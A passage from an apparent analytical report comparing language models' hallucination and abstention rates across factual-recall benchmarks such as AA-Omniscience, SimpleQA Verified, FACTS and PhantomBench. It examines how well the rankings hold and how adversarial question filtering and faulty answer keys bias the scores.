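| Qwen3 30B → 235B | 36% → 72% | 14% → 8% | 79% → 72% |
| gpt-oss-20B → gpt-oss-120B | 22% → 47% | 56% → 39% | 28% → 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | 78% → 89% | 0.4% → 0.3% | 98% → 97% |
| GPT-5-mini → GPT-5 | 46% → 83% | 50% → 10% | 7% → 42% |
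| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Opus 4.1 | 44% → 57% | 49% → 37% | 12% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% → 84% | 1% → 2% | 94% → 87% |

Only GPT-5 fits the prediction well. Llama 3.1 405B matched many more entities than its smaller counterpart and guessed far less. In the other five pairs, the guessing rate changed by seven points or less, even where the larger model matched twice as many entities. Filter mistakes probably inflate the strongest models' rates, since only 11% of GPT-4.1's replies failed to match and the filter may have wrongly rejected some of those. GPT-5's increase could therefore be smaller than it looks.

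### Same developer, different training

Differences between the rows of that table are much larger than most differences within them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro guessed nearly every time they lacked the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 seldom did. The two models in each pair differ in what they know but were trained with the same company's methods. This favours the explanation that guessing depends more on developers' choices than on what a model knows.

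Hallucination rates fell sharply between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models, from 98% to 7% for the mini versions and from 97% to 42% for the larger ones. GPT-5 nevertheless matched slightly fewer entities than GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 models reason before answering and the GPT-4.1 models don't, so reasoning may have contributed to the drop, along with other differences in training.

A comparison of two related models also suggests that guessing depends on more than how much a model knows. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B by shrinking Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and training it further, and both matched 55% of the entities. The Nvidia version hallucinated on 24% of the questions and the original on 7%, mostly because the Nvidia version declined fewer questions. The two models' knowledge wasn't perfectly matched, because the Nvidia version also got more details wrong (43% against 27%) and had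 probably lost some knowledge, but that loss alone wouldn't make a model decline less.

The table below splits the change in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience between an older and a newer model into two parts. The knowledge column shows how wrong answers would have changed if the newer model had kept the older one's hallucination rate. The last column shows the rest of the change, which comes from guessing more or less often. All figures are for the first version of the test.

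| Older → newer model | Accuracy, points | Wrong answers per 100 | Change from knowledge | Change from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1 | 40 → 22 | +1 | −19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | +4 | 38 → 19 | −4 | −15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Claude Opus 5 | +15 | 20 → 24 | −6 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | 53 → 40 | −15 | +2 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.5 | +19 | 32 → 37 | −10 | +15 |
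| GPT-5 → GPT-6 Astra | +22 | 49 → 19 | −19 | −11 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus → Claude Fable 5.1 | +31 | 31 → 24 | −15 | +8 |

Calculating the two parts in the opposite order would move some points between the last two columns but wouldn't change any plus or minus sign.

More knowledge reduced wrong answers in all six pairs where accuracy rose, but guessing increased in some pairs and decreased in others. The top two rows are the most informative, because accuracy barely changed while wrong answers fell by almost half. In both pairs, the newer model must have declined many questions that its predecessor had answered wrongly, so it must have been possible to notice those gaps in knowledge. Artificial Analysis attributed GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the test to its lower hallucination rate.

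The rows with larger gains in accuracy fit the idea of hard-to-notice gaps better. In four of the five, all but the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the newer model guessed more often when it lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Argon is another counterexample, because it is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but guesses far less. So a large gain in knowledge may tend to raise the hallucination rate, but developers can more than offset this effect.

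Training choices probably explain more of the difference between models than knowledge does, though we can't tell from these pairs which choices are responsible. To isolate the effect of knowledge gaps that are hard to notice, researchers would need results for individual questions to compare how often two models decline questions that neither can answer.

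## Whether rankings hold across tests, subjects and languages

Most of the hallucination rates compared so far come from AA-Omniscience. If readiness to guess is a lasting trait of a model, other tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Accuracy rankings mostly hold across tests. Abstention rankings held fairly well among the leading models of 2025, but poorly in a larger comparison from 2026. In that comparison, some models guessed on nearly every question they failed to answer correctly in one test, but declined most such questions in another.

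### Subjects

In the launch results of AA-Omniscience, models from three developers each led at least one of the six domains. Jackson and colleagues ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

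Some of this movement could be due to chance. The test's 6,000 questions are split across six domains, an average of 1,000 each, so the Index for a single domain has a margin of error of about five points, compared with two for the whole test. The 600 public questions are far too few for comparing subjects, as Jackson and colleagues warn.

The domain rankings also use the Index, so Claude 4.1 Opus may have led in law because it answered more questions correctly or because it more often declined to answer instead of guessing. The rankings are a good reason to check a model's results in a particular field before using it there, but they are weak evidence that models' tendency to guess varies by subject.

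### The other tests

Two of the tests closely resemble the original SimpleQA. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues selected 1,000 of the original questions, which are about obscure facts, such as how many games a college basketball player played in one season. They ran 13 models on this set in 2025, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite has 2,104 questions on topics that many users have shown interest in, and some read like search queries ("kevin abstract hometown"). According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, three people checked each question and answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each response three times.

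HalluLens also includes short questions with one answer, which Bang and colleagues describe as much like SimpleQA's. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer most questions on both tests but few on AA-Omniscience.

For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names and terms to make names for more than 60,000 things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appear in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Any information a model gives about one of these things counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is a share of all prompts.

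*HalluHard* (2026) uses 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, in which an early mistake can affect later answers. It counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference fails or its content lacks support. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. These figures can't be compared with the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which has a different denominator.

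### The same models on three tests

Eight models have results on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. The hallucination rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates, using the AA-Omniscience definition. Ranks are in brackets, and the lowest hallucination rate ranks first.

| Model | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy, FACTS | Hallucination rate, SimpleQA Verified | Hallucination rate, FACTS |
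|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% (1) | 63% (1) | 98% (6) | 95% (7) |
| o3 | 52% (2) | 57% (2) | 99% (7) | 96% (8) |
| GPT-5 | 51% (3) | 56% (3) | 89% (3) | 70% (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% (4) | 52% (4) | 99% (8) | 92% (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% (5) | 31% (5) | 96% (5) | 93% (6) |
| o4-mini | 23% (6) | 20% (6) | 95% (4) | 87% (4) |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% (7) | 16% (8) | 28% (2) | 20% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% (8) | 20% (7) | 24% (1) | 43% (2) |

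The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.98 for accuracy and 0.83 for the hallucination rate, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The hallucination-rate rankings differ mostly among models that guessed more than 90% of the time on both tests, and differences of a few points between those models hardly matter. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini are far from the other six models on both tests.

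AA-Omniscience is a harder comparison, because its questions cover professional subjects and its prompt invites models to decline to answer. Ten models have results on both AA-Omniscience and FACTS. The AA-Omniscience figures are for version 1. They come from the March 2026 leaderboard, except those for Claude 4.1 Opus, which are from the launch.

| Model | Accuracy, FACTS | Accuracy, AA-Omniscience | Hallucination rate, FACTS | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience |
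|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% (1) | 56% (1) | 94% (8) | 91% (10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% (2) | 39% (5) | 95% (9) | 87% (8=) |
| Grok 4 | 58% (3) | 41% (3=) | 81% (7) | 64% (6) |
| o3 | 57% (4) | ≈ 38% (6=) | 96% (10) | 87% (8=) |
| GPT-5 | 56% (5) | 41% (3=) | 70% (4) | 82% (7) |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% (6) | 38% (6=) | 80% (6) | 51% (4) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33% (7) | 36% (8) | 55% (3) | 48% (3) |
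| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% (8) | 46% (2) | 80% (5) | 60% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% (9) | 22% (9=) | 43% (2) | 41% (1) |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% (10) | 22% (9=) | 20% (1) | 42% (2) |

The rank correlation between FACTS and AA-Omniscience is 0.86 for hallucination rate and about 0.65 for accuracy. The two tests may not have used the same effort settings. For example, GPT-5.1's accuracy on FACTS is 12 points below GPT-5's, which looks more like a result for GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Using other AA-Omniscience settings for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini lowers the correlation for hallucination rate to 0.78 at worst and barely changes the correlation for accuracy.

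Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for most of the disagreement on accuracy. It ranked second on AA-Omniscience and eighth on FACTS, and without it the correlation is close to 0.9. It declined only 14% of the FACTS questions, and answering all of those correctly would have raised its accuracy to about 45%, still well below GPT-5, so caution can't explain its low rank. Relative to the other models, it probably knew more about professional subjects than about musicians' hometowns and boxers' records.

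Grok 4 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience but a higher one on FACTS, and both differences are too large to be chance. A very small test, *MonperrusBench*, put the two models in the same order as FACTS. Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of himself, a computer scientist who isn't widely known, and counted the errors. GPT-5 made none and Grok 4 made at least nine, including invented awards. This is one question about one person, so it can't establish which model guesses more in general. But given the FACTS result, AA-Omniscience alone isn't enough to call either model more cautious.

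### English and Arabic

The largest comparison is in *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six open models built for Arabic and English. The Jais team tested 34 models, including their own, on SimpleQA Verified, an Arabic translation of it, and AA-Omniscience. A language model produced the translation and people verified it. The table shows hallucination rates for seven of the larger models, with reasoning set to high effort or above where the model allows it.

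| Model | SimpleQA Verified, English | SimpleQA Verified, Arabic | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 97% | 99% | 88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 97% | 97% | 17% |
| MiniMax M3 | 55% | 55% | 8% |
| Jais 3 375B | 6% | 23% | 17% |

On SimpleQA Verified, two of the three frontier models compared, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered nearly as many questions correctly in Arabic as in English. In both languages, when they didn't answer correctly, they almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash never declined.

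Claude Sonnet 5, the third, was more cautious in English than in Arabic. Its F-score and hallucination rate together determine the other figures:

| Claude Sonnet 5, per 100 questions | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 26 | 25 |
| Wrong | 27 | 44 |
| Declined | 47 | 31 |

The model kept its knowledge in Arabic but lost much of its caution, so testing it only in English would underestimate how often it answers wrongly when people ask in Arabic. The largest Jais 3 model shows the same pattern, giving about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions in English and 22 in Arabic, although its developers built it for Arabic speakers. Differences in grading could explain part of these gaps, since the Jais team names its judge, a Gemma 4 model, only for the English tests.

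The models rank fairly similarly in the two languages. The rank correlations below exclude the six Jais 3 models and cover the other 28. Knowledge is measured by F-score on SimpleQA Verified and by accuracy on AA-Omniscience.

| Comparison | Knowledge | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, English and Arabic | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, both in English | 0.90 | 0.38 |

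Models' ranking by hallucination rate changed more between tests than between languages. The true value of the 0.38 correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.65. Many of the 28 models are small and guess almost every time on SimpleQA Verified, so much of their order there is due to chance. Including the six Jais 3 models, which often decline to answer on every test, raises the correlation to 0.62.

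### Prompts, graders and kinds of question

The Jais team used the same grader for both English tests, so the grader can't explain why the order of models changed so much between the tests. The choice of grader doesn't seem to matter much for the order on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, because GPT-4.1 graded one and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the other, and the two tests' rankings still agree closely.

The Jais results also provide a check on AA-Omniscience itself, because a different team ran it with a different grader. The team apparently used the 600 public questions, since every accuracy figure is a multiple of a sixth of a percentage point. Hallucination rates were close to those in Artificial Analysis' own run, at 94% compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% compared with 89% for Qwen3.5 397B. Accuracy differed more. Qwen3.5 397B scored three points higher in the Jais run, and GPT-5.6 Sol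 scored about 11 points higher, at 70.5%. A more lenient judge or training on the public questions could have contributed, but the figures don't show which.

The prompt is a more likely cause of the disagreement between the tests. AA-Omniscience's prompt invites models to decline, and assuming the Jais team kept that invitation, most models responded to it. Of the 28 models, 24 declined more readily on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA Verified. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the median share it declined was about 4% on SimpleQA Verified and 20% on AA-Omniscience.

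The size of the change varied widely between models, though. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from never declining to declining 54% of the questions it missed, and Nemotron 3 Ultra went from 3% to 83%, but GPT-5.6 Sol only went from 1% to 6%. This looks like a real difference between models that hold back when invited to and models that guess regardless. The two tests also differ in their questions, so settling this would take an experiment that gave the same questions with and without the invitation. Claude Sonnet 5 declined less readily on AA-Omniscience, so the prompt can't be the only factor.

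Effort settings can affect abstention more than differences between models do. At low effort, the Jais 3 models declined fewer than 3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions they did not answer correctly, in either language. At high effort, they declined 80% to 94% of them in English. On AA-Omniscience, they declined 22% to 62% even at low effort. The claim that Jais 3 rarely guesses is therefore true only at high effort. The Jais team did not isolate which part of the training produced this behaviour.

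Rankings also depend on the kind of question. HalluScore, an Arabic test that the Jais team also ran, has 621 questions, of which 266 contain a false or unanswerable premise that a model should reject. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86%, GPT-5.6 Sol 82%, Claude Sonnet 5 72% and Jais 3 375B 71%. The top two were the frontier models that almost never declined a SimpleQA Verified question. They may have done best here because a model needs to know a subject to notice a false premise, and because more than half the questions have ordinary answers.

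Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior also varied between tests. On SimpleQA Verified, it guessed instead of declining to answer on 98% of the questions it didn't get right, but it gave false information for only about 23% of prompts in samples of PhantomBench's invented terms and names. Recognizing that something doesn't exist is evidently a different task from recognizing that one doesn't know a fact about something real.

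Even on PhantomBench, the models' ranking depends on how the question is worded. Jung and Gonen asked about each invented term in several ways. The table shows how often four models gave information about these terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
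| gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

gpt-oss-20b did better than Llama 3.1 8B when asked directly whether a term exists, but far worse when the question assumed that the term exists. Llama ranked higher under every wording except the direct question.

### General caution and self-knowledge

A model can score well on invented concepts either by recognising them as unfamiliar or by declining many questions of every kind. To distinguish the two, Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts that appear at least 500 times in the same text collection. An ideal model would decline every question about the invented concepts and answer those about the common ones.

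Most of the models Jung and Gonen compared declined much more often on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that declined most reliably on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more often on common ones than the other models did. Jung and Gonen conclude that these three models' good performance may come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

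This probably overstates the problem a little, because some of the refusals may have been sensible. When models declined a question about a common concept, they often accepted that the concept existed but objected to the question, for instance because an abstract term has no place of discovery.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented concepts with real but rare ones, which appear at most 15 times in the collection. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and question set, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare ones and only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. If general caution alone explained abstention, the two correlations should be closer, so models do seem to respond to unfamiliarity. But the 64 combinations come from only eight models, so they provide weaker evidence than 64 independent observations would.

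A ranking by hallucination rate can't distinguish these explanations, because the rate ignores the questions a model got right and doesn't show how many more it could have answered. For example, the largest Jais 3 model had the lowest hallucination rate of the 34 models on SimpleQA Verified in English, at 6%. Per 100 questions, it gave about three right answers and six wrong ones and declined the other 91. When it answered, it was right only about a third of the time, compared with about 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

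The Jais 3 models also withheld some answers they could have provided. At low effort they attempted far more questions and their F-scores rose, which is possible only if they also answered more questions correctly. Some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but a guess is unlikely to be right when the question asks for an obscure name or date. At high effort the models were very cautious, and whether they declined a question was a poor indicator of whether they could answer it correctly.

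A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 PhantomBench responses that counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about a related concept.

### Which rankings are stable

Rankings by accuracy are the most stable. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which ranks differently on a test of professional subjects than on a test of topics the public looks up.

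Among 2025 models, the most and least cautious were also consistent across tests. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more readily than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, FACTS and AA-Omniscience, which use different questions, prompts and graders. On all three tests, the hallucination rate was at most 54% for Claude Sonnet 4 and for GPT-5-mini at every effort setting from medium up, and at least 87% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B guesses less than Gemma 2 9B on both KGHaluBench and PhantomBench.

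Models that abstain more often than others seem to do so even when they can search. FACTS has a separate set of 1,884 questions that models answer with a search engine. The abstention rates of 15 models on this set and on the closed-book set have a rank correlation of 0.79. GPT-5-mini abstained on 68% of the closed-book questions and 23% of the search questions, but the lower rate was still among the three highest with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank changed most, from eleventh to fifth.

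The order of models in the middle of the rankings changes between tests, and so does the size of the gaps. GPT-5 and Grok 4 change places, as do Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hallucination rate near the middle of a leaderboard therefore applies only to the prompt and effort setting used in that test.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or the Gemini 4 models. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon guessed so much less than Claude Fable 5.1 that the two would probably rank in the same order on another test of short factual questions. But Argon may guess more when it isn't invited to decline, because Gemini 3.8 Flash declined more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly on AA-Omniscience and none of them on SimpleQA Verified.

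## How the choice of questions can favour one model

Tests rank models differently partly because of how their makers choose questions. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help to compare them, so test makers look for ones that current models get wrong. In adversarial collection, a writer proposes a question, a model called the filter model tries to answer it, and the question stays in the test only if that model fails. This makes the test harder, but it also fills the test with questions that expose the filter model's weaknesses.

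### SimpleQA's rule

The person writing each SimpleQA question saw responses from four OpenAI models and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to Wei and colleagues, if none of the four was incorrect, the writer had to start again with a new question. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, so a question could qualify even if only GPT-3.5 got it wrong. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the rule more loosely, saying that most questions had to cause hallucinations in GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

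Wei and colleagues used only OpenAI's models to select SimpleQA's questions. They treat their results for Claude as a "sanity check" on whether the questions were hard only for GPT-4o, and conclude from the Claude models' low scores that SimpleQA is probably hard for frontier models in general. Those scores don't establish that it is equally hard for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Any bias from the selection would be against OpenAI's models. GPT-4o was still more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lead would probably be at least as large on questions that weren't selected this way.

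SimpleQA included a question only if at least one of four responses from GPT-4 models was wrong. Abstentions did not count as wrong, so this rule may distort hallucination rates more than accuracy. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 200 of the 400 questions it did not get right. On a test made up of only the 200 it got wrong, its rate would be close to 100%. SimpleQA's rule is much milder than this, but it still favours questions on which GPT-4 models guessed. This may be part of the reason GPT-4o had a much higher hallucination rate on SimpleQA than on AA-Omniscience.

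Adversarial collection also gives question writers a reason to repeat themselves, because once they find a type of question that models reliably get wrong, they can write many more like it. Haas and colleagues suspect that poorly designed incentives explain SimpleQA's clusters of near-identical questions, such as eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, which Haas and colleagues consider unfair to models that are weak at dates.

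### A worked example

Models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a test maker keeps only the 400 that A missed. If the two models' errors are independent, B is as accurate on these questions as on the rest, so it scores about 60% on the new test. A scores zero, although both models were equally accurate on the original 1,000 questions.

Real models learn from similar text and tend to miss the same obscure facts. The more their errors overlap, the smaller B's advantage becomes.

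| Questions both models miss | B's correct answers on the 400 kept | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (independent errors) | 240 | 60% | 0% |
| 220 | 180 | 45% | 0% |
| 280 | 120 | 30% | 0% |
| 340 | 60 | 15% | 0% |
| 400 (identical errors) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Under SimpleQA's rule, the size of the bias also depends on how much the four filter models' errors overlap. If each model is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the test keeps the 870 of the 1,000 questions that at least one of them misses. Each filter model then scores 54% on those 870, and an outside model with independent errors scores 60%. If the four filter models all miss the same questions, the test keeps only those 400 and they all score zero. Versions of GPT-4 probably share many mistakes, so the real effect was likely in between.

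### Why the filter model recovers and later models seem to improve

Model A wouldn't score exactly zero if someone asked it the 400 questions again. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times and found that answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be right.

Suppose model A always answers 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, never answers 300 correctly, and is right half the time on the other 200. On the first attempt it misses about 400 questions, which are the 300 and about 100 of the 200. If the same model, unchanged, is asked those 400 again, it gets about 50 right and scores about 12.5%.

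A successor that also got 600 of the original 1,000 questions right, but missed only 280 of the 400 that A missed, would score 30% on the filtered test, compared with 12.5% for A. The developer could report a large improvement even though neither model knows more than the other.

The choice of questions may explain some of OpenAI's progress on SimpleQA since GPT-4o. Most of that progress is probably real, because GPT-5 is also much more accurate than GPT-4o on AA-Omniscience, and GPT-4o is not known to have been used to filter that benchmark's questions.

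### Studies that changed the filter

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias by using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. They started with four existing test sets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two with multiple-choice questions on common sense. For each filter model, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

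Stronger filters made the tests harder for almost every model. On one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to another. Phang and colleagues note that some reordering is expected, because a few questions can change a model's rank when all scores are close to chance.

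Chance doesn't explain why almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers used it to filter the questions, while none rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

Phang and colleagues also examined test sets that people had written to fool a particular model, which is closer to how OpenAI made SimpleQA. On two rounds of questions written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at about chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. Only two of the 18 models had been used to make these sets, so the researchers draw no strong conclusions from the results. All 18 were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they chose between given options instead of recalling facts. The study is good evidence that choosing questions this way lowers the score of the model they were chosen against, but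 it can't reliably show how large the effect is in SimpleQA.

SimpleQA Verified allows a rough check on newer models. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. The table shows how seven models' F-scores changed from the original test to SimpleQA Verified, using the same grader for both.

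| Model | Relation to the filter models | Change in F-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | filter model | −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | successor to a filter model | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | same family as a filter model | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | successor to a filter model | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | same developer as a filter model | +1.8 |
| o3 | same developer as a filter model | +1.9 |
| o4-mini | same developer as a filter model | +2.9 |

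Scores fell for GPT-4o and the two Claude models, as the theory predicts, and rose for OpenAI's reasoning models. The changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and o3 are small enough to be due to chance. Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and corrected answers, so the filter may not have caused all the differences. Still, a shift of three or four points could reorder models with similar scores.

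### AA-Omniscience and GPT-5

AA-Omniscience used one model, GPT-5, to write, filter and revise its questions. Jackson and colleagues judged the questions' difficulty by testing them on models from many developers, so no single model's mistakes should dominate the test as they could in SimpleQA.

Jackson and colleagues warn that the questions' structure and wording may suit GPT-5 and related OpenAI models. GPT-5 also removed questions it classified as ambiguous, which would add to the advantage because it is more likely to interpret the remaining questions in a way that matches the answer key. The advantage is limited because the answers come from published sources rather than GPT-5's memory, so a model still needs the relevant fact to answer a question in familiar wording.

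The difficulty check could have the opposite effect. If GPT-5 was among the models used to discard easy questions, the test lost some that GPT-5 could answer. Jackson and colleagues don't list the models used for this check or explain how they combined the results, so readers can't tell which bias is larger.

The scores don't show a large bias in either direction. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy at launch, 39%, and scored within two points of each other on Google's FACTS test. But this comparison covers only one pair of models and could easily miss a bias of a few points. A better test would be to have another company's model write questions from the same sources and see whether the models' ranking changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models to write future questions, but they haven't published such a comparison. Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its methodology which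 model wrote the new questions in version 1.1.

### Faulty answer keys

Adversarial collection also selects for faulty questions. A SimpleQA writer who had the wrong answer in mind would have marked a model's correct response as incorrect, so the question would have met the difficulty rule. The second person's independent answer was meant to catch these errors but couldn't catch them all.

This problem gets worse as the filter model gets better. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a faulty answer key, and the filter model is always marked wrong on those. A model that knows 60% of the other 970 answers misses 388 of them, so a test built from its apparent failures has 418 questions, of which 7% are faulty. A model that knows 90% misses only 97, so the test has 127 questions, of which 24% are faulty. Phang and colleagues similarly found that with stronger filter models, the people who had labelled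 the remaining questions agreed less on the answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Faulty keys also affect cautious and bold models differently. The next table illustrates the effect if 3% of the questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience had a faulty key, and if models attempted those questions as often as any others and were marked wrong every time they did. The true percentage is unknown. The other figures, which leave out partly correct answers, follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis published in September 2026.

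| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 57.5 | 82 |
| Marked wrong | 7.5 | 19 |
| Marked wrong because of a faulty key | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Faulty keys' share of measured errors | 23% | 13% |
| Published hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Hallucination rate with corrected keys | 12% | 48% |

Astra attempts more questions, so faulty keys cost it more points, but they make up a larger part of Argon's errors.

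### Gemini 4 Argon between versions 1 and 1.1

Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis, while Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. The firm hasn't published Astra's accuracy on version 1.1, so the table gives limits based on Astra's hallucination rate and the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Astra wasn't among the top three on the Index, so it can't have scored more than 46.

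| Per 100 questions | Argon, v1 | Argon, v1.1 | Astra, v1 | Astra, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 48 | 63 | at most 64 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 2 | 19 | at least 18 |

Chance in the choice of questions can't explain Argon's result. Argon incorrectly answered about 450 of the 6,000 questions in version 1, but only about 60 of the 3,000 in version 1.1. It also gained four points on the Index, while the average model lost two, according to Artificial Analysis.

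Corrected answer keys can't be the whole explanation either. To lower Argon's rate from 15% to 4%, corrections would have had to remove five or six of its 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon attempted only 57.5% of the questions, so the answer key would have had to be wrong for about one question in ten. Astra attempted more questions, so the same corrections should have lowered its rate to below 40%.

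A new grader is also an unlikely cause. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader on August 6, nearly two months before it published Argon's first results, so both of Argon's scores should come from the same grader.

That leaves a change to Argon itself, or harder new questions that Argon declined and Astra guessed at. Harder questions would also hide any benefit that Astra got from corrected keys. Artificial Analysis doesn't describe how it found the faulty questions, but it may have looked among those that certain strong models appeared to miss. Corrections found this way would help those models, and others that give the same answers, more than the rest.

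Corrected answer keys and harder new questions together seem the most likely explanation, because they could account for both models' results. Artificial Analysis could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing Argon's results from each run on the questions shared by both versions. If Argon gave far fewer wrong answers to those questions in the second run, the model or its settings must have changed. Until those results are published, it is safer to conclude that Argon rarely guesses on this kind of test than to rely on the exact figure of 4%.

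### Remedies and what they cost

Test makers can use several filter models from different developers, as Haas and colleagues did. Phang and colleagues expect this to reduce the disadvantage for any one model but to require much more computation. It also wouldn't solve the problem of disputed answers, because every filter they tried favoured questions on which people disagreed.

The rule for combining the filters matters too. For a physics test called CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that each of seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Each of the seven lost the same 30 correct answers, so the filter couldn't change their order, but it can still favour a model outside the group. If one of the seven solves 50 of the 70 problems, it scores 50% on the 40 that remain. An outside model that also solves 50, but only 27 of the 30 removed, scores 58%. The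 method took 2,450 attempts and left a test of only 40 problems.

Leaving the questions unfiltered avoids the bias entirely but means checking many more answers. If a model gets 90% of ordinary questions right, 1,000 questions yield only 100 misses for calculating a hallucination rate. Collecting 400 misses would take 4,000 questions, each with a checked answer. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which describes a test for social bias, gives the prohibitive cost of checking many items by hand as one reason for filtering with three models. A compromise that requires less checking is to add a modest random sample of unfiltered questions to the filtered set. If a model ranks much lower on the filtered questions than on the random ones, the filter is a likely reason.

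Verifying answer keys takes skilled labour and makes a test easier. About 3% of SimpleQA was faulty even after OpenAI's checks. When Haas and colleagues cleaned their set, the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model. They then removed 73 questions that their filter models could all answer, which lowered the score to 55.6. It is better to clean a set before filtering it, because removing easy questions from an uncleaned set raises the proportion of faulty ones.

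Fresh private questions no longer target the mistakes of old models, but outsiders can't check the answers and nobody can compare the scores directly with earlier ones. Running the same models on both versions, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1, shows how much the scores changed. The average change of two points, however, is of little use for a model like Argon, whose score moved in the opposite direction.

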